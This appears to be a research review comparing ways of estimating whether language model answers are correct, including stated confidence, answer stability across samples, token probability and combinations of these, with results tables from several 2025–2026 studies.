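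Recalibration can make an overconfident model look underconfident. Using a cutoff of 0.5, the team counted 86 questions with low stated confidence and high stability, and 9 with the opposite pattern. They concluded that the imbalance was largely an artefact, because recalibrated stated confidence almost never reached the cutoff.

### A number, a label or a decision to pass

The audit measured stated confidence in three formats: a number, a label, and a decision to answer or pass. In the third, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing scored zero. The team had required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every two formats, but all three correlations were far lower. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the label, −0.07 between the number and the decision, and 0.25 between the label and the decision.

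With these points, the expected score from answering is p − 2(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of being right. This is positive when p is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should answer, for an expected 0.7 points. Yet the models passed in 26.8% of the 13,121 cases where they had stated 90 or more, so about 3,500 decisions contradicted the stated confidence.

The correlations between formats do not show which format predicts correctness best. They are low partly because the numbers barely varied, which leaves little for another format to correlate with. Still, a result for "stated confidence" in models this small applies only to the format that produced it.

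*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar ceiling in a separate pre-registered test on 524 trivia questions. Seven small models, including two from the audit, stated a confidence of 95 or higher in 91.7% of their usable replies on average. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Switching to ten verbal classes did not help, and five of the models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right, compared with 59% to 76% before. The prompt may have caused this drop, since it asked the models to rate "the answer above" without asking them to write one.

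Larger models also favour a few round numbers, but the numbers they choose better predict whether their answers are correct. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on knowledge, arithmetic and misconception questions. Each model's three most common confidence values made up 78% to 92% of its replies, yet AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. Gemini stated a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those.

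Dai and Wang also changed the confidence scale and measured metacognitive efficiency, a ratio that compares how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model performs the task. Efficiency was higher on a 0 to 20 scale than on a 0 to 100 scale for every model, rising from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. On a 60 to 100 scale, it fell to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 because the model still chose values near the top instead of spreading them across the range.

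Rounding itself seems to reduce discrimination only slightly. Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced each stated number with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This increased the number of distinct scores per dataset from at most 12 to at least 630, but the average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The finer scores were mainly useful for setting cutoffs. With them, a developer could reach 98% accuracy on one set of reviews by rejecting 28% of the answers instead of 40%.

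### The same answer scored in different contexts

The measure that stated confidence is compared with can be just as sensitive to the setup. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability instead of answer stability. It tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. Each model gave one answer and one stated confidence per question, using the single-guess prompt from Tian and colleagues. Kim and Kang then calculated each answer's token probability, changing only the text in front of the answer and keeping the answer, stated confidence and correctness grade fixed.

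For an answer with n tokens of probability p₁ to pₙ, the token score is their geometric mean:

token score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This prevents a long answer from getting a low score just because it has more probabilities to multiply. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, followed by "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
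| The question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| The question and an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 | – |
| The full prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 and an average ECE of 0.433. It ranked answers better than token probability did when token probability was measured after the bare question, but worse when it was measured under the prompt that had produced the answer. Moving from the bare question to that prompt raised the AUROC of token probability in all 20 combinations. In eight of them, it also changed which signal ranked answers better, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie in both contexts.

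ECE also reversed in eight of the 20 combinations, although the average ECE of token probability was nearly the same in both contexts. Token scores were usually too low after the bare question and always too high under the full prompt. For a model that is right 70% of the time, an average score of 0.15 is much too low and 0.73 is about right, but for one that is right 30% of the time, 0.15 is closer. So the full prompt gave the better-calibrated token scores in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

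The method of calculating ECE mattered much less than the context. Three alternative methods moved the gap between the signals by 0.005 to 0.027 on average, while changing the context moved it by 0.287. The number of reversals stayed at eight with anywhere from 5 to 50 groups. A stricter rule for marking answers had a large effect after the bare question (0.181) but almost none under the full prompt (0.005).

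Most of the improvement in ranking came from the instruction to give a short guess. Adding the request for a probability made little difference. A likely reason is that a model often answers a bare question with a full sentence, so the short answer gets a low probability even when the model would answer correctly. Results with multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. When both prompts asked for a single letter, AUROC changed by only 0.043 on average, and the better signal was always the same under both prompts.

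Stability should be less affected by this problem, because researchers who group samples by meaning count "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as the same answer. Kim and Kang did not test this. Their result matters mainly for studies that use token probability as a stand-in for stability, and it matters less when the answers are letters, as in the medical test by Bentegeac and colleagues.

Recalibration did not solve the problem either. When the team fitted a rule in one context and applied it to another, the Brier score was on average 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with a rule fitted in the right context. This is a large loss compared with the scores of 0.17 to 0.20 from correctly fitted rules. A developer who changes a prompt therefore has to refit the rule, even if the model and questions stay the same.

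### Plausible wrong answers

Kim and Kang also tested whether stated confidence depends on the answer itself. They wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model fill in only the probability. The supplied answer was either correct or a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question.

On average, the models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than the wrong one. The correct answer got more confidence in 32% of the pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, this gives an AUROC of 0.55 for choosing between two answers to the same question. The models were much less confident in absurd answers, giving an average of 0.18 to answers taken from unrelated questions, compared with 0.76 for plausible wrong ones.

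Even the small confidence advantage for correct answers depended on how they were worded. On TriviaQA, the correct answer got 0.074 more confidence than the wrong one when it was written in its standard form. When it was written as the first alternative spelling or name in the answer key, it got 0.019 less than the wrong one.

The AUROC of 0.70 for the models' own answers was much higher, but it compares answers to different questions. A model can score well on it by stating less confidence on hard questions, even if it can't tell which answer to a given question is right. The supplied answers were also a harder test because they came from difficult questions. On questions where a plausible wrong answer was available, the models' own answers were right only 24% of the time, so the models often lacked the knowledge to recognize the correct answer.

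## Reasoning models and the number of samples

The models that Kim and Kang tested gave short answers without working through the question first. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. The chain may help a model judge its answer, but it also makes every extra sample take much more computation, so the number of samples each signal needs matters more.

Del and colleagues measured both signals while varying the number of samples. They used three open reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Of the 17 question sets, three covered mathematics, eight covered other sciences, and six covered what the paper calls humanities, including law and business. Most questions were multiple choice, but GSM8K and the AIME, a competition for high-school students, required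 a numerical answer.

### One table that supports both sides

Each sample contains a chain of thought, an answer and a stated confidence cᵢ, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If m of the K samples give the majority answer, stability is m/K as before, and

stated confidence = (sum of cᵢ over the m samples with the majority answer) / m

If six of eight samples answer B with an average confidence of 0.85 and the other two answer C, the stated confidence is 0.85 and the stability is 0.75. The confidence stated in the two C samples affects neither number.

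The team generated ten samples per question. To estimate the AUROC with K samples per question, they drew K of the ten at random, calculated the scores, and measured the AUROC over the whole question set. They repeated the draw many times and averaged the results. The published error margins therefore include variation from sampling but not from the choice of questions. They are also artificially narrow at K = 8, because any two draws of eight from ten share at least six samples.

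| Signal and number of samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence, 5 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.723 |
| Stated confidence, 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Stability, 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Stability, 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Stability, 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
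| Average of both, 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both, 5 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
| Average of both, 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

When both measures use eight samples, stated confidence predicts correctness better than stability in all three subject groups and on 13 of the 17 question sets. When a single stated confidence is compared with the stability of eight samples, stability is the better predictor in all three groups and on 13 of the 17 sets. The subject-group results also hold for each of the three models separately, although gpt-oss-20b's two scores in the sciences differ by only 0.001 in the second comparison.

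Which of the two comparisons matters depends on how many samples a developer already has. A developer with eight samples needs to know which signal makes better use of them, while one with a single answer needs to know whether generating seven more is worthwhile. Stability needs about five samples to match the confidence stated in a single answer. With five, it predicts correctness better in mathematics and the humanities and slightly worse in the sciences.

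Many earlier studies compared stability across several samples only with a single stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues used five samples, Tian and colleagues ten, and Lyu and colleagues 40. Their results for stability therefore include the benefit of using more samples. Averaging stated confidence over the same number of samples would not necessarily have reversed these results, because averaging does not always improve it. In the radiology test by Han and colleagues, a single stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the average over 20 samples for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

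The number of samples also changes which answer is being judged. A single stated confidence applies to one answer, while the eight-sample scores apply to the majority answer, which is right more often. Going from one sample to eight raised average accuracy from 89.6% to 91.9% in mathematics, from 79.1% to 81.0% in the sciences and from 65.9% to 67.7% in the humanities. For DeepSeek-R1-8B on the AIME, it rose from 66% to 75%. In the unmatched comparison, the two kinds of score are therefore tested on partly different errors. Del and colleagues did not test how well eight-sample stability predicts whether the single answer is right, so the effect of this difference on the ranking is unknown.

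### Where stability leads at equal budgets

With eight samples each, stability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence on four question sets: the AIME (0.900 against 0.817), law (0.668 against 0.594), physics (0.794 against 0.786) and engineering (0.835 against 0.830). Physics and engineering were close to ties.

The AIME result is fragile because the set has only 60 problems. With eight samples, gpt-oss-20b got 98.2% of them right, so its AUROC depends on how the score ranks about one wrong answer. Qwen made about eight errors and DeepSeek about 15. For DeepSeek, stated confidence was the better predictor (AUROC 0.952 against 0.897).

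This small set has a large effect on the mathematics averages because each of the three sets counts equally. Without the AIME, one stated confidence and eight-sample stability both average 0.74, so the reversal in mathematics almost disappears. When both measures use eight samples, stated confidence's lead grows, at 0.81 against 0.74.

The prompt's wording also contributed to the low AIME score for stated confidence. The main prompt told the model to treat its answer as fixed and to focus on the certainty or doubt it had expressed. A plain request for a confidence number raised the single-sample average in mathematics from 0.694 to 0.732. It made less difference in the sciences (0.761 to 0.772) and slightly lowered the score in the humanities (0.714 to 0.700). Some of the gain in mathematics may be noise, since the main prompt scored 0.713 on the same sets in the main experiment.

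Law is a firmer exception because it has 1,101 questions and stability predicted correctness better than stated confidence for all three models. Using eight samples raised the AUROC of stated confidence only from 0.574 to 0.594. Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 on professional law questions, where five-sample stability had an AUROC almost identical to the reasoning models' 0.655. The reasoning models got only about half of the law questions right, and longer reasoning evidently did little to help them identify which answers were correct.

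### Why long reasoning may weaken stability

On GSM8K, stability has lost most of its former advantage. With five samples, its AUROC was 0.927 for GPT-3.5 in Xiong and colleagues' test, but averaged 0.682 for the three reasoning models. Even with eight samples, Qwen's stability reached only 0.597, while its stated confidence reached 0.777. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this drop, because they distort AUROC most when a model is accurate, and these models get about 95% of the problems right.

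Del and colleagues suggest another cause. A reasoning model can consider several answers and reject most of them within one sample, which resolves some of the uncertainty that would otherwise make samples differ. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) supports the first part of this account. It analysed 15,282 chains of thought from 15 models and found that training models to reason increased self-correction and hypothesis testing.

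For example, suppose a model's first idea is answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. If it answers immediately, two samples agree 58% of the time. If it instead has five such ideas in each chain of thought and gives the most frequent one, it answers A 84% of the time, and two samples agree 73% of the time. The answers become more stable whether A is right or wrong. But B comes up at least once in 83% of the chains, so the model could still take it into account when it states its confidence.

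To test whether long reasoning weakens stability, Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology questions. For the same number of tokens, stability was markedly weaker at high effort, while stated confidence remained strong and kept improving with more samples. This fits the explanation that long reasoning resolves alternatives inside a sample, but longer samples also mean fewer samples for the same number of tokens. Althoubi found that the same Qwen3 models used about 4.5 times as many tokens with reasoning switched on. At that ratio, two long samples would use as many tokens as nine short ones. In the main experiment, going from two samples to eight raised the AUROC of stability by 0.08 to 0.09. The test therefore shows that stability is a less efficient use of tokens at high effort, but not how much of the loss comes from alternatives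 resolved inside a sample.

Althoubi's own experiment avoids this problem by taking eight samples per question with reasoning on and eight with it off. It uses two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and runs each with the same weights in both modes.

| Model and questions | Stability, reasoning off | Stability, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-8B, four other sets | 0.869 | 0.805 |
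| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-32B, four other sets | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Reasoning lowered the AUROC of stability in all four comparisons, but only by 0.02 to 0.06. Stability predicted correctness better without reasoning on only three of the five individual question sets. Averaged over all eight models in the study, including those from other families, stability was a very slightly better predictor for the reasoning models.

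Althoubi also measured directly whether wrong answers become more alike. If a question has n wrong samples, of which nₐ give the particular wrong answer a, then

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The index is the probability that two wrong samples drawn at random give the same answer. If three of four wrong samples agree, it is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5. With reasoning on, the index was higher for both models on all five question sets, by a median of 0.13. For the smaller model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509.

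Reasoning also makes models more accurate, so the remaining errors might simply come from harder questions. To check this, Althoubi kept only the questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. So reasoning does make wrong answers more alike, but the resulting loss in AUROC is modest.

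### Reasoning before stating a number

Long reasoning can have the opposite effect on stated confidence. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) controlled how long a model reasoned before giving an answer and a confidence. They used DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and 270 open-ended questions, about half of them factual and half mathematical. If the model finished before using its allotted tokens, the software added "Wait" to make it continue. When the tokens ran out, the software cut off the reasoning and requested the answer.

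For comparison, the team sampled ten answers per question without reasoning and calculated semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and is related to stability.

| Questions | Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| All 270 | Stated confidence, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
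| All 270 | Ten samples, no reasoning | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |
| Factual | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual | Stated confidence, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Factual | Ten samples, no reasoning | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematical | Stated confidence, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
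| Mathematical | Ten samples, no reasoning | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

Without reasoning, stated confidence predicted correctness barely better than guessing, while sampling predicted it well. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC of stated confidence reached 0.85. The factual questions provide the clearest evidence that reasoning itself improved the confidence scores. On these questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy by only two percentage points but raised AUROC by 0.18.

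When the two methods used about the same number of tokens, sampling still ranked answers better, especially in mathematics. Across all questions, stated confidence needed roughly 15 times as many tokens to come close to sampling's performance. But the two methods were applied to different answers. On the mathematical questions, the model was right 56% of the time after reasoning and 25% of the time when the team took the most common of ten immediate answers. A developer who chose sampling for its higher AUROC would therefore get far fewer right answers on these questions.

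With 200 tokens, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 over all the questions, lower than on either the factual or the mathematical questions alone. The overall AUROC also depends on comparisons between right answers of one type and wrong answers of the other, so the model probably stated too much confidence on mathematics relative to facts. Sampling did not have this problem, as its overall AUROC lay between its AUROCs on the two types.

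These results are compatible with those of Del and colleagues, even though the preferred signal differs. Podolak and Verma sampled short answers without reasoning. There is plenty of variation between such answers to measure, but the model has little to base its stated confidence on. Every sample in Del and colleagues' study included a long chain of thought. Samples vary less in that setting, and the model can base its stated confidence on its reasoning.

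Podolak and Verma overgeneralize when they conclude that a model has no usable estimate of its own uncertainty until it has written out alternatives. In the medical test by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-4o stated its confidence right after a single answer letter and still reached an AUROC of 0.70. DeepSeek R1-32B may also do unusually badly without reasoning because it was trained to reason first.

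Part of the evidence for the claim comes from a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which read the chain of thought and predicted the final answer. The uncertainty of its prediction had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence, so the chain contains enough information to rank the answers about equally well. However, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so DeepSeek's stated confidence did not just reflect what GPT-4o-mini could read in the chain.

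The reasoning in a chain of thought seems to be a more useful guide to correctness than its expressions of doubt. Del and colleagues had models read a finished chain of thought and rate the answer. When the models were prompted to focus on hedging and hesitation, AUROC was 0.676 in mathematics, 0.720 in the sciences and 0.680 in the humanities. When they were prompted to check the reasoning, it was 0.738, 0.764 and 0.715. Similarly, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that reasoning training makes models acknowledge uncertainty more often, but that these acknowledgements were often unrelated or negatively related to correctness.

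*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) says reasoning models express their confidence better because of "slow thinking", which includes exploring other approaches, verifying answers and backtracking. But more reasoning does not always help. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports the same fall in AUROC as Kale for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic questions. The ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and the paper suggests that a long chain of thought can sometimes produce false certainty.

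### Averaging the two signals

Del and colleagues got their best results by combining the signals:

combined score = ½ × stability + ½ × stated confidence

With only two samples, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.842 in mathematics, 0.802 in the sciences and 0.749 in the humanities, each higher than either signal alone achieved with eight samples. It was also higher than both eight-sample signals on 14 of the 17 individual question sets. On the other three (the AIME, law and graduate-level science), it was at most 0.014 below the better signal. With eight samples, it had the highest AUROC of the three scores on every set.

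The formula shows why two samples are enough for a large gain. With two samples, stability is 1 if they agree and 0.5 if they don't, so most pairs of questions have the same stability. Agreement adds 0.25 to the combined score, as much as an extra 50 points of stated confidence. Reasoning models' stated confidences rarely differ by that much across the questions they answer, so the score mostly ranks questions by agreement and uses stated confidence to break ties.

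The exact weights matter little. Del and colleagues varied the weight on stability from 0 to 1. AUROC was nearly the same over a wide middle range and dropped clearly only near 0 and 1, where one of the two signals gets almost no weight.

To explain the gains, the team measured how similarly the two signals rank questions, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of question pairs that the signals put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was low with two samples and rose with more samples. It was also lower in mathematics than elsewhere. Combining the signals helped most where the correlation was lowest, as expected if each signal catches errors that the other misses.

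Stated confidence and stability must both predict correctness for combining them to help. A low correlation between them is not enough, because a random number would also have a low correlation with stability and would add nothing. Some of the low correlation at K = 2 arises because stability measured from two samples has only two possible values, so it can't closely follow the order of a finer confidence score.

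The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Del and colleagues compare the two-sample combination with a single stated confidence and report gains of 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in the other two groups. When the baseline is stated confidence averaged over the same two samples, the gains are 0.108 in mathematics and 0.044 and 0.045 in the other groups. Most of the extra gain in mathematics comes from the AIME. On the other two mathematics sets, the gain over this second baseline averages 0.051, close to the gains in the other groups.

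Taking more than two samples can also make the chosen answers more accurate. When two samples disagree, the program picks one at random, so the chosen answer is no more accurate on average than a single response. At least half of the answers picked this way are wrong, and low agreement makes them easy to flag, which may partly explain the two-sample combination's high AUROC. An eight-sample vote corrects some of these errors.

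Averaging did not reliably help in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, where stated confidence alone already had an AUROC of about 0.95. Results from other studies also depend on which signals are combined and how. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared four methods on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that is not trained for long reasoning. One of them, CoCoA, is a hybrid, but it combines consistency with the probability of the answer's tokens instead of with stated confidence. It multiplies two measures of uncertainty:

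CoCoA uncertainty = (−log probability of the answer) × (average dissimilarity to the other samples)

The table gives AUROC. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension. "Weighted" is the Avg-Conf formula of Xiong and colleagues applied to five samples.

| Questions | Stated, one sample | Stated, weighted | Consistency, five samples | Token probability | CoCoA, ten samples |
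|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.646 | 0.636 | – | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD | 0.573 | 0.746 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.736 | – | 0.838 | 0.786 |

CoCoA improved on token probability by at most 0.014 and did clearly worse on GSM8K. Its main advantage was calibration, with the lowest ECE of all the methods on SQuAD and GSM8K. Multiplying the two signals may limit its ability to rank answers. If all the samples mean the same thing, the dissimilarity is close to zero and so is the product, however improbable the answer. CoCoA therefore largely ignores token probability on stable errors, where a second signal would be most useful, whereas an average would still use both signals.

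The weighted score raised AUROC substantially on SQuAD and GSM8K, where a single stated confidence was close to useless, but not on BoolQ or TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, consistency alone did much better than the weighted score. Token probability was the strongest single signal for this small model, but it may be less useful in reasoning models. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), their uncertainty is spread along the chain of thought rather than concentrated at the answer.

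Wang and Zhang (2026) ran a larger comparison in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. They tested 24 methods that need no access to a model's internals, using four models and four dataset settings. Hybrid methods, which combine several signals, also did well under most conditions, but no method was best in all of them.

Adding more signals does not always help. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals, including agreement, token probability and response length, on MATH-500. Compared with agreement alone, the combination's AUROC was on average 0.012 higher across all five question sets, but 0.0003 lower across the four sets not used for fitting. This result does not contradict Del and colleagues, because the six signals did not include a confidence stated as a number, and Del and colleagues used equal weights, which required no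 fitting.

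## Stable wrong answers on graduate-level science questions

Long reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, but models also repeat wrong answers when they reason very little. Ding measured how often this happens on hard questions, using runs that 53 students submitted for a graduate computer science course. The students sent each question to a model 50 times at a temperature of 1, which produced 265,000 samples. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and the full GPT-4.1.

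The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options, and every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000. The students wrote their own prompts, and an average of 2.5 students ran the same question under the same condition, so the data also show whether an error recurs when the wording changes.

| Model | GPQA: mean stability | GPQA: majority right | GPQA: rank correlation | AIME: mean stability | AIME: majority right | AIME: rank correlation |
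|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 |
| Mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 |
| Mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 44% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 |

The rank correlation is between stability and whether the majority answer is right. Two other groups of students also ran mini without step-by-step reasoning and got correlations of 0.30 and 0.26 on GPQA and 0.59 and 0.55 on AIME. Every correlation was positive, and every model's was higher on AIME than on GPQA.

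### Four options or a thousand answers

Agreement between samples is weaker evidence that a model knows the answer when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model knows the answer to 500 of 1,000 questions and guesses at random on the rest. With four options per question, two samples will match on all 500 known questions and on about 125 of the others, so a fifth of the matches are guesses. With a thousand possible answers, two guesses match only about once in a thousand questions, so nearly all the matches are on questions the model knows.

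With 50 samples, random guessing among four options gives an average stability of about 0.32 and almost never reaches 0.8. Most stable errors must therefore come from a bias toward a particular wrong answer, which is more likely on multiple-choice questions because they include plausible wrong options.

Althoubi's collision index, the chance that two wrong samples match, measures the strength of these preferences. For the two Qwen3 models without reasoning, it was 0.61 and 0.65 on GPQA, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 0.33. On AIME it was only 0.10 and 0.14. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set with ten options, it was about 0.60, although random choice would give 0.11, so having more options did little to spread the errors. Wrong answers seem to repeat more when the model picks from a list than when it produces its own answer, although the subjects differ too.

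*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* used Ding's data to estimate how much of the agreement on wrong answers such preferences explain. For each question, the team estimated from other students' runs how often the model picked each wrong answer, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

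The rest of the agreement on AIME disappears if preferences in the simulation can vary between runs. They plausibly did vary, because the students used different prompts. When the team ran five newer open models under one fixed procedure, a constant preference for each question explained almost all the agreement. Drawing more samples from the same prompt would then only measure that preference more precisely.

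### Why the most stable model was hard to rank

GPT-4.1 was the most stable of the three models on GPQA, but it was no more accurate than mini. Its stability was at least 0.8 in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. For mini, 62% of the results were this stable, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

The published shares also imply that about 65% of GPT-4.1's unstable answers (those below 0.8) were wrong, as were about 68% of mini's. Stable answers were therefore more accurate than unstable ones, at about 52% versus 35% for GPT-4.1 and about 64% versus 32% for mini.

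GPT-4.1's stability is *saturated*, meaning that most of its scores are at or near the top of the scale. In about 59% of GPT-4.1's pairs of a right and a wrong answer, both answers have a stability of at least 0.8, compared with 35% for mini. The answers in these pairs can be ranked only by small differences in stability.

Saturation is a problem when the answers in the top band are wrong. About 71% of GPT-4.1's wrong majority answers were in that band, compared with 46% for mini. Many of these errors also persisted when the prompt changed. Ding counts a model as confidently wrong on a question when its stability is at least 0.8 and at most 30% of its samples are right. By that definition, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every student who ran them.

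On AIME, GPT-4.1 and mini had the same mean stability, 0.46, but GPT-4.1's correlation was much lower (0.31 against 0.52), so saturation cannot explain the difference. Formatting may be one cause. Ding notes that many confident errors on AIME were replies from which the software could not extract a number, so some replies counted as agreeing may not have given the same answer.

All the accuracies in the students' runs are low for these models. OpenAI's April 2025 launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, reports scores on GPQA Diamond of 66.3% for GPT-4.1 and 65.0% for GPT-4.1 mini. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, an independent leaderboard that uses step-by-step prompts, lists 65.4% and 67.9%, respectively. The two models are about equally good at these questions in both sources, but the scores also suggest that the models performed well below their best in the students' runs.

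Step-by-step reasoning made mini's stable answers more often correct but no more common. In a paired comparison, 59% of results had a stability of at least 0.8 both with and without it, but the share of those results that were wrong fell from 39% without it to 28% with it. Ding did not test GPT-4.1 with step-by-step reasoning, so the 48% error rate applies only to GPT-4.1 without it.

### Post-training as a possible cause

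Ding suggests that post-training, the later stages of training such as RLHF, may have made GPT-4.1 overconfident by concentrating probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Ding did not test this.

A simple calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. Let q be the probability that the model gives A. Training to predict text works best at q = 0.6, where stability matches accuracy. If training instead gives one point for every right answer, the expected score is

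0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1. The model then always answers A, so its stability is 1 while its accuracy is still 60%.

Other models show this pattern. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1 from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When base models answered without step-by-step reasoning, the share of samples that gave the most common answer nearly always matched that answer's accuracy. Many post-trained models were overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version trained further on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but the latter was no longer well calibrated after further training on preferences between answers.

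*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised ECE by 13.1 points.

The effect is not universal. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, because the majority answer was almost always right even when many samples disagreed with it. The hypothesis also does not explain the main contrast in Ding's data, between the full model and mini. Both are post-trained, so post-training would have to concentrate the full model's answers more strongly than mini's.

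### A recorded version and shuffled options

The students did not record which version of each model they used, and OpenAI can update a model without changing its name. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions from April 2025, one fixed prompt and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 was again more stable than mini (0.89 against 0.82) at equal accuracy (48%). The rank correlations between stability and correctness were 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, and the 95% interval for their difference ran from −0.37 to 0.26. The repeat was too small to confirm that stability predicted correctness less well for GPT-4.1 than for mini.

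Some of the stability on GPQA may come from the position of the options. A model that tends to choose C can repeat it 50 times, whatever option C contains. To test this, Ding ran 48 questions in their original order and in two random orders, with 50 samples each time. Mini chose the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, both before and after shuffling.

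Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. Avoiding D does not explain these drops. Each letter was the right answer to 12 of the 48 questions in the original order, so a model that avoids D should lose about as many points before a random shuffle as after it. The intervals for mini's two accuracies overlap, so part of its drop may be chance.

Position mattered much less in a test of reasoning models on law school admission questions with five options. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options of 1,037 questions for eight models. For the six large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, shuffling changed whether the answer was right on only 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions. For the two small models, the figure was 25% to 30%, but about as many answers became right as became wrong. Reasoning before answering may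 reduce the influence of position, but the large models got 93% to 99% of these questions right, so there was little room for any effect.

A developer can keep position out of the stability score by shuffling the options before every sample and counting the model's choices by content instead of by letter.

### Errors that different models share

A second model could expose stable errors if they were specific to one model. Ding checked whether they were by running three Claude models on the same 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples per question. The students' runs also included GPT-4.1 answers to 46 of these questions for comparison.

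| Claude model | Questions both it and GPT-4.1 got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

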